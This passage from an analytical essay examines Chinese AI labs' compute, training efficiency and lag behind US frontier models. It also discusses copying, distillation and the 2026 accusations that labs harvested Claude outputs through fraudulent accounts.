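That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, R1's base model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for about 57 days, using 2.788 million chip-hours, of which 2.664 million went to pre-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek noted that this excludes its earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also isn't what DeepSeek actually paid, according to Mynavi News' *中国AIは本当にOpenAIに追いついたのか？* (2026).

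R1 added little to DeepSeek's reported training costs. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of reinforcement learning and data preparation at $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3's final run. This figure also leaves out earlier experiments, some of which DeepSeek ran on smaller models and older A100 chips.

Estimates of how many chips DeepSeek has vary. High-Flyer described a cluster of 10,000 A100s, which it bought before US export controls. In January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer also had about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data supplier Scale AI, said the same month that he understood that DeepSeek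 had about 50,000 H100s, which US rules barred it from buying. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek has faced several investigations over whether it got restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

On either estimate, DeepSeek had roughly a tenth of the compute of OpenAI, the lab it was trying to match. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so the 50,000 chips SemiAnalysis estimated amount to roughly 25,000 H100e. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 15 times as many. If Wang was right, OpenAI had about eight times as many.

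SemiAnalysis's estimate also suggests that V3's final run used a small part of DeepSeek's compute. Ten thousand H100s and 10,000 H800s could supply 175 million chip-hours a year, and the run used 1.6% of that. DeepSeek also trained other models and served customers, so the rest was not all for research. Still, the press praised DeepSeek for training a model for $5.6 million, and the lab probably had far more compute for experiments than that sum could buy.

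### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek's largest saving in training came from the mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary network, every parameter takes part in processing every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Primers • DeepSeek V4* gives the output of such a layer as

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Expertᵢ(x)

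Here x is the token's current representation, gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives expert i, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. The computation per token therefore depends on the number of experts chosen, not the total number. V3 has 256 experts in each of these layers and the router chooses eight for each token. One additional expert handles every token.

V3 uses about an eighteenth of its parameters for each token, but the saving in compute is less than 18-fold because an ordinary model of the same size would be more capable. DeepSeek's earlier paper on the design, *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), has a fairer comparison, in which a mixture-of-experts model matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with about 40% of the operations, a compute factor of 2.5. Google researchers had worked on mixture-of-experts models for years, and DeepSeek's contribution was to make the experts smaller and more numerous.

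DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to write text. A model looks back at every earlier token as it writes, so it stores two lists of numbers for each one, called keys and values. With long texts, this key-value cache fills the chip's memory. DeepSeek's method stores one much shorter list and computes the keys and values from it when needed. DeepSeek reported that V2, released in May 2024, needed 93% less cache than its previous large model. V2 also cost 42.5% less to train, though that figure includes the effect of the mixture-of-experts design. A smaller cache mainly makes models cheaper to run, which also helps research because reinforcement learning requires a model to write enormous numbers of trial answers.

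DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, where many developers used 16-bit ones. An H800 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit operations, and each 8-bit number takes half the memory. Rounding errors can build up and spoil the training, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps in higher precision. In its tests, the model's prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

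Comparing labs by chip-hours captures this saving, but comparing them by FLOP doesn't, because an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 340 trillion per second on each chip. That is 35% of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers and 17% of its peak for 8-bit numbers, so the chips still spent much of their time waiting for data.

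The H800's slow links make the waiting worse. They carry 400 gigabytes a second between chips in the same server, compared with 900 for the H100. This is a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models, because the experts sit on different chips and each token has to be sent to them. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing this traffic, scheduled calculation and communication to overlap, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. DeepSeek hasn't published how much these measures saved. A lab with H100s would have gained less from them.

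GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning, removes the need for a second model. Older methods train a "critic", often as large as the main model, to predict how well an answer should score. GRPO has the model answer the same problem several times and compares the answers with each other:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − average of r) / standard deviation of r

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i. If one answer in four is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives the right answer an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek avoids the memory and compute a critic would use but has published no overall figure for the saving. It also hasn't measured the combined gain from all these methods. Because gains from different methods overlap, multiplying the separate figures would overstate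 the total.

### R1 and o1

In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 came close to the December 2024 version of o1. AIME is a US mathematics competition for school students, MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real software.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
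| MATH-500 | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 48.9% |

The differences between R1 and o1 in mathematics and coding are too small to mean much, and o1 was ahead on science. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives 4 × 10²⁵ for o1 as a "speculative guesstimate". The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. If both estimates are right, R1 used a tenth as much compute as o1.

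R1 also came later than o1, and methods improve all the time. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. But nearly all the compute in the estimates went into the underlying models, GPT-4o and V3, which were released 227 days apart. The table shows how much the compute needed for a given capability would fall over each interval, at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year and at both ends of its range.

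| Yearly fall in compute needed | Over 130 days | Over 227 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| 10× | 2.3× | 4.2× |
| 50× | 4.0× | 11× |

The longer interval is the better guide. At the central rate, ordinary progress accounts for a factor of about 4.2 in the tenfold gap, leaving R1 about 2.4 times as efficient as the trend predicts. At the top of the range, ordinary progress accounts for the whole gap. At the bottom, DeepSeek was more than six times ahead of the trend, which would be remarkable.

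The leftover factor of 2.4 is easy to explain without assuming that DeepSeek did better research. The figure for OpenAI's compute is a guess, and an error of a factor of two would remove most of the difference. GPT-4o was also trained on images and sound, unlike V3. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true interval may be longer. DeepSeek may also have trained on the outputs of American models.

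Amodei, at a rival lab, came to a similar conclusion. In the January 2025 essay that described Anthropic's compute factors, he wrote that V3 came close to US models seven to ten months older at a much lower cost, which he considered roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in costs. He was arguing for stricter export controls, which gave him a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but the arithmetic supports him. As with GPT-5 and Grok 4, though, a comparison on one date can't show which lab was improving faster.

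### V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, sixteen months after V3. According to a summary by Aesop Academy (2026), V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, and V4-Flash has 13 billion out of 284 billion. DeepSeek pre-trained both on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to Quartz (2026). Estimating compute as 6 × active parameters × tokens gives about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Pro, not counting post-training. That is 2.9 times V3's figure, or about 2.2-fold growth a year, compared with fourfold for OpenAI's total computing power.

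It is not clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Tom's Hardware said DeepSeek trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips, without any Nvidia chips. But according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, Huawei claimed only that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, and DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia's. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei had adapted its chips to run V4 and that leading Chinese models still depended on US chips for training. A mixture of Huawei and Nvidia chips, with V4-Pro trained mostly on Nvidia's, fits these accounts best.

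DeepSeek has been open about its shortage of compute. It charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", and expected the price to fall sharply once it had more Huawei hardware. In July 2024 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their architectures and training methods were worse, and that getting less out of their data doubled this to about four times as much. DeepSeek is the best-known efficient lab, but six months before it released R1, Liang thought that labs like his were less efficient than the leaders.

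DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the best closed models, according to Tom's Hardware. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated that it was about eight months behind, roughly equal to GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's published test scores would put it level with models released two months before it.

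| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025, mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench, coding, unpublished | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private, abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4-Pro did about as well as the American models on public mathematics problems and much worse on tests whose questions developers can't easily obtain. Across all nine tests, CAISI rated it at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. CAISI works for the US government, which wants to know how far ahead American companies are. But it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to rule out faults in its set-up.

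In September 2026 DeepSeek replaced V4-Pro with a smaller model, V4.1-Flash. The new model has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them to read each token and 16 billion to write one (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek claims that it gets better results than V4-Pro, and credits new pre-training methods and more reinforcement learning. If a model with a third of V4-Pro's active parameters beats it within five months, DeepSeek's methods are improving quickly. To calculate a compute factor, we would also need to know how many tokens DeepSeek used and how much reinforcement learning it added.

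The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) is mostly about shrinking the key-value cache. Among other changes, DeepSeek reuses cached data across layers and stores it as 4-bit numbers. The new cache needs a quarter of the fast on-chip memory and an eighth of the disk space of the previous generation's. These changes make the model cheaper to serve, which matters to a company short of chips. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reports that DeepSeek's servers were down for about five hours in mid-October and that some experts blamed a lack of compute.

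*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) found that early outside tests supported the claim that the model performs well for its price, but did not show a clear lead in capability. According to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, the October update scored 45 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. It was also among the worst models on the firm's test of whether a model admits what it doesn't know.

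### Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Xiaomi

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any DeepSeek model, so Moonshot has not relied on small models to save compute. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. The company rents its compute, mostly abroad, which leaves it more exposed to US policy than labs with chips in China.

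Zhipu is developing both larger and smaller models. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, its next flagship, GLM-5.5, has about 3 trillion parameters and missed its November 2026 release date. That month Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and claimed that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim.

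MiniMax, which has the smallest known R&D budget of the group, used the same approach as DeepSeek. It reported that reinforcement learning for its M1 reasoning model, released in June 2025, took three weeks on 512 H800s at a rental cost of about $535,000, a little under twice the figure DeepSeek gave for R1. It also replaced the usual attention calculation with one that takes less compute on long texts. The phone maker Xiaomi doesn't publish its AI compute. Its MiMo-V2.6-Pro is one of the few models that cost less per task than V4.1-Flash in the Artificial Analysis tests.

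These labs all published their model weights, which makes them easier to study than OpenAI or Anthropic. They made similar choices and learn from each other, so they aren't four independent tests of whether little compute is enough. Many Chinese labs, for example, use mixture-of-experts designs like DeepSeek's.

The leaders of these labs disagree about whether the gap between Chinese and American AI is closing, and their own views sometimes change. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said early in 2026 that the gap might be widening. By June, after GLM-5.2 had reached second place in a global ranking, he told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's best model within the year (Shen 2026, *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*).

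### How far behind they are

Even a careful estimate of the lag in months depends on how the analyst defines the lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains why. Suppose the leading model scored 150 in January and 158 in May, and a Chinese lab releases a model scoring 154 in September. The lag is four months measured from the May model and eight measured from the January model. Fitting a line through the leading scores, as CAISI does, gives six months.

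Epoch AI has tracked Chinese and American models on its capabilities index since 2023, and every model at the frontier in that time was American. A separate series compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a slightly larger gap than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measures cyber-attack skills on a version of the index with only security tests, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open model.

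| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best US models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Best open and best closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tests, 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| V4-Pro and US models, April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| V4-Pro and closed models, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek |

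The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking skills together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which a model must build a working attack from a known software flaw. According to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, K3 scored 32.2% overall in the assessment, while the top US models, which the institutes didn't name, averaged 76.2%. These scores can't be converted into a lag in months, but the gap is much larger than the one between Chinese and American models on public mathematics tests.

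Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes instead that the gap between the best US and Chinese models has almost completely closed, and Caixin Global (2026) reports its figure as 2.7%. A gap of a few percent can still mean a lag of several months. On Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap between open and closed models is 8 points, about 5% of the leading model's score in September 2026.

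The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of method. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index, in which private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of the weight. According to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, V4.1-Flash scored 32 on it and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Eleven days after the October update, V4.1-Flash was therefore 26 points behind instead of 13. The new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so contamination by public questions is not the only possible reason for the wider gap.

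The lag was roughly stable until the summer of 2026. The change from three months to four in the open-model series is well within the noise of such estimates, and CAISI also found a steady lead of about eight months. There are signs that the lag has widened since then. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind Opus 5.5 on the new index in October and 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 a month later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The article suggests that the lag could reach nine months, but that is a projection, and a lag always grows between a lab's releases and shrinks when its next model arrives.

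If training compute at the frontier grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's total computing power has, and efficiency improves tenfold, effective compute grows 40-fold a year. By this rough calculation, a lab with equally good methods but a tenth of the training compute would be 7.5 months behind. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, the lag would be 11 months. The measured lags of four to eight months are close to these figures or shorter, so these labs' methods are about as good as the leaders', at least on the tests in the indices. But a steady lag is consistent with a lab either discovering good methods itself or learning them from others.

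### Scarcity or secrecy

One explanation of DeepSeek's record is that a shortage of compute makes labs look harder for efficient methods. Another is that labs with a lot of compute have equally good methods but keep them secret, so DeepSeek looks unusually inventive because it publishes its methods.

Some of DeepSeek's work fits the first explanation well. The company engineered around the H800's slow links, a problem that export controls had created, and it has repeatedly worked on memory, which is also scarce. In an Epoch AI essay on labs with little compute, Anson Ho suggests another mechanism. A failed training run costs a rich lab many times more, so it may prefer a recipe it knows will work. Meta, for example, said in its Llama 3 report that it chose an ordinary network over a mixture of experts to keep training stable.

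This is better evidence about what labs with little compute work on than about how fast they progress. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the shortage of compute also gives researchers at Chinese labs less freedom to try new ideas, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. She puts salaries at about an eighth of those in US labs. Ho compares junior researchers' pay, adjusted for prices, and finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay only about twice as much as DeepSeek. Ho thinks labs with little compute are, if anything, less likely to find new methods faster.

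The few disclosures from compute-rich labs give the second explanation some support. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models and disclosed how much compute it had used to train them. The larger took 2.1 million H100-hours, fewer chip-hours than V3's final run, and the smaller took about a tenth as many as the larger. Less than seven months after R1 came out, the smaller model matched its 71.5% on GPQA Diamond with perhaps a fourteenth of the chip-hours, if R1's total includes V3's. At tenfold progress a year, the trend predicts a 3.5-fold saving over that period. OpenAI probably trained the small model on the outputs of much stronger ones, whose compute the figure omits, so the true gain is probably smaller. Still, this comparison gives no evidence that OpenAI had been less efficient than DeepSeek.

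Prices suggest something similar. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model of similar ability, and found V4-Pro cheaper on five of seven tests. The results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. DeepSeek's model was somewhat better value, but OpenAI, which has far more compute, sold a comparable model at a comparable price. This is weak evidence about the labs' methods, because prices include profit margins and a company can sell at a loss.

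Three kinds of evidence would separate the explanations. If OpenAI published the training compute and dates of GPT-4o and o1, anyone could work out whether DeepSeek was ahead of the trend. Dated internal records, from former staff or a court case, could show whether closed labs used something like latent attention before DeepSeek published it in May 2024. And a lab with both recipes could measure the difference directly by using each to train models of the same size on the same data.

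A change in US policy may provide a fourth. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for renting Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s of advanced compute abroad. It affects some labs much more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei. Moonshot's compute efficiency should now improve faster than DeepSeek's if scarcity speeds up the search for efficient methods, and more slowly if research speed depends on compute.

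The early reports concern release dates. The Business Times cites a person familiar with Moonshot who says the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute. Releases would slow even if its research were as fast as ever, because a large final training run needs chips too. American companies also tightened their defences against distillation in the same months, and people close to Zhipu and Moonshot say this has slowed both labs. To tell these effects apart, outsiders would need to know the training compute of each new model. They can often estimate it for open-weight labs from published parameter and token counts, as long as the labs keep publishing them.

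## How copying and distillation narrow the gap

A lab that trails the leader by four to eight months may be doing nearly as much original research as the leader, or it may be relying mostly on the leader's results. In the earlier example of two labs, leaks let the poorer lab's models improve as fast as the richer lab's, although the poorer lab's own research was only a third as fast.

Economists use the word "spillover" for knowledge that one firm pays for and another uses. In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho asked whether spillovers could make up for having a tenth as much compute. He argues that they close the gap only if they help labs with little compute more than labs with a lot. If a published trick doubles the efficiency of both kinds of lab, the gap in effective compute is still tenfold.

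### Published methods and open weights

Copying from published work is the easiest kind to document. Barnett's catalogue shows that DeepSeek used other organisations' published methods alongside its own. Copying also takes fewer resources than inventing, as the NanoGPT speedrun showed.

Published methods are available to every lab, including the largest. Ho points out that big labs still follow the academic literature, and that a lab with open models is especially easy to copy. Because DeepSeek publishes more than OpenAI or Anthropic, the labs with the most compute may now learn more from other labs' papers than they share in their own.

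Open weights can also help American companies. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* translates a Chinese government claim that many US AI companies have distilled Chinese models for their own research. The ministry gave no examples. Ho has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models, though he doesn't know how credible they are.

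### Staff and the knowledge that something works

Researchers who change employers bring unpublished knowledge from their old lab, including which ideas failed. That should be especially useful to a lab with too little compute to repeat the failed experiments, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Ho mentions people moving from OpenAI to Mistral, a French AI company with much less compute, but also notes that people move to places with more compute, particularly from universities to large companies. Ho guesses that higher pay is part of the reason most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. Overall, staff moves may well favour the labs with more compute.

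A lab can also learn just from seeing that a rival has succeeded. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab shows that something works, others put serious effort into reproducing it.

His clearest example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design, including its use of attention, but not the detailed architecture, training objectives or training techniques. DeepMind published those in July 2021, on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, according to figures Ho read off a chart. He estimates that RoseTTAFold used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's total, but guesses that AlphaFold 2 still used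 its compute more efficiently.

This is good evidence that skilled researchers can get most of the way to matching a result from a broad outline. It is weaker evidence about labs that are short of compute, because both training runs were tiny. At the price used earlier for final training runs, AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10²¹ FLOP would cost less than $7,000. A university could afford to try many versions of a model that size, but not of a frontier language model.

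Reasoning models are a closer comparison. After OpenAI announced o1, several labs released their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. Ho has heard, and finds believable, that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. If so, release dates mostly reflect how long labs take to turn a method into a product, rather than how long they take to copy it.

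The labs that followed o1 had already done some relevant work, though. DeepSeek, for example, had published GRPO. OpenAI's announcement may have helped DeepSeek decide where to direct work it had begun, in which case R1 is partly a copy and partly DeepSeek's own research. We can't tell from the time between o1 and R1 how much of R1 came from each.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. Labs now also use the word for training on the teacher's finished answers, which are usually all an outsider can get. In The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a former Alibaba engineer says this appeals to labs with few chips because they can pay once for an expensive answer and reuse it in training many times. The article describes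 a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The most useful measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. Epoch AI put the results side by side.

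| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How well distillation works depends heavily on the test. A student a fifth of R1's size scored less than five points below R1 on MATH but 22 points below it on GPQA Diamond. The smallest student scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gets 25% because each question has four options. It kept about 19% of R1's advantage over guessing, while the 32-billion-parameter student kept about 80%. The largest student is nearly as big as R1, so it saved little compute if Alibaba pre-trained it on a similar amount of text.

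Ho estimates that distilled models reach a given GPQA Diamond score with several times less pre-training compute, and a given MATH score with several orders of magnitude less. He suspects this difference mainly reflects how easy it is to do well on a particular test, so he looked for cases where the distilled model kept about 95% of the original's performance across many kinds of task. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

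One of these examples is measured in tokens and another in parameters, and neither converts neatly into training compute. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and concludes only that it weakly suggests a several-fold saving, which seems fair.

Distillation needs much less data than pre-training. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion it used to pre-train V3. Epoch AI says in a note that the Qwen models learned from R1's full output probabilities. But the R1 paper describes ordinary training on written examples, which an outsider with enough of R1's answers could also have done.

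Distillation has limits. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tests their developers aimed for, and OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that reasoning well across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error. A lab that distils would still have to build and pay for that training. Distillation also depends on the leading labs continuing to sell access to their best models.

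### The 2026 accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said their rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused seven Chinese labs, including those three, and reported much larger numbers.

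| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

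Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. Two days before the September report came out, the FBI, the National Security Agency and other US agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

None of the three labs had responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't answer a request for comment made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said the US accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, since companies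 in both countries distil.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot's most direct reply came from an employee, Randy Xian. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports his sarcastic reply that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

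Xian is right that nobody could pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in that time. But a lab can add a rival's outputs late in post-training, and Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models. Anthropic's September report is mostly about its Opus models, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes in detail was Zhipu's. So the public evidence that Moonshot used Claude is stronger than the evidence that it used Fable specifically.

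According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This fits the accusation but doesn't prove it, because text written by Claude is common on the web and a lab could train on it by accident.

Anthropic is a competitor and has long supported export controls, and it has published summaries of its evidence instead of the underlying records. Its counts of exchanges also don't measure the amount of training data, because they include some requests from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers. Anthropic says the companies secretly passed these requests to Claude, answered them with its output, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

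If each exchange used about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. MiniMax's come to 130 billion and Alibaba's to 1.5 trillion. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, so the accusation against MiniMax in February was far more serious than the one against DeepSeek. DeepSeek's July count is large enough to matter, but it can't explain V4, which DeepSeek had previewed in April.

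None of these figures measure how much better the models became. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, but it gives no numbers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

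### Whether copying can close a tenfold gap

Ho expects labs with little compute to find new methods no faster than labs with more, and he doubts that copying helps them enough to matter. He thinks distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap by "several times" without closing it. He doesn't rule out that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change this.

His argument is easier to assess if we separate the two components of effective compute. Without leaks, the richer lab in the earlier example led 23-fold through better methods and tenfold through larger training runs. Copying methods can remove at most the 23-fold lead, and the poorer lab still trains on a tenth of the compute. Distillation can reduce this remaining gap, because the student model benefits from compute that the richer lab used to train the teacher.

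Ho doubts that copying helps much, but his reasons vary in strength. He says that even a lab that understood a rival's innovation on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept advancing. This delay applies to changes in pre-training, but a lab can add new post-training methods to a model it already has, as DeepSeek did when it built R1 on V3. Ho also cites a paper in which a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their R&D by 10%. Extrapolated to a tenfold increase in the other firms' R&D, that would at most double the firm's value. However, market value is a poor measure of research speed, and Ho says the comparison is indirect.

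His point that knowledge flows both ways is also weaker than it seems, because open exchange helps the lab with less compute more, unless the lab with more compute keeps its own methods secret. If the two labs in the example shared everything and never duplicated each other's discoveries, the lab with less compute, which does research about a third as fast, would contribute roughly a quarter of their combined progress on a logarithmic scale. It would get the other three quarters from its rival.

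MIRI estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the compute could match the model about 7 to 10 months later. Rohin Shah's criticism of how the estimates treat inefficient models suggests a somewhat longer wait. The leader will have moved on by then, so catching up to the older model is consistent with Ho. But a lab that fails to close the gap could still stay within a year of the frontier, which is often what matters to governments deciding on export controls.

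Distillation can also make a lab's methods look better than they are. In the earlier calculation, a lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods was 7.5 months behind. If distillation let that lab use a third as much compute for the same result, it would be only about 4 months behind. If it distilled this much and was still 8 months behind, its methods would be roughly 3.5 times less efficient than the leader's. The measured lags of 4 to 8 months are consistent with anything from equally good methods to considerably worse ones, depending on how much each lab distils.

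Copying can't replace research, since even labs with little compute, such as MiniMax and Zhipu, still use most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs. Some of this work is presumably checking other labs' ideas, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's method for filling in missing text. This pattern shows that copying takes considerable compute, but not how much these labs discover for themselves.

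### Comparing labs on what they did first

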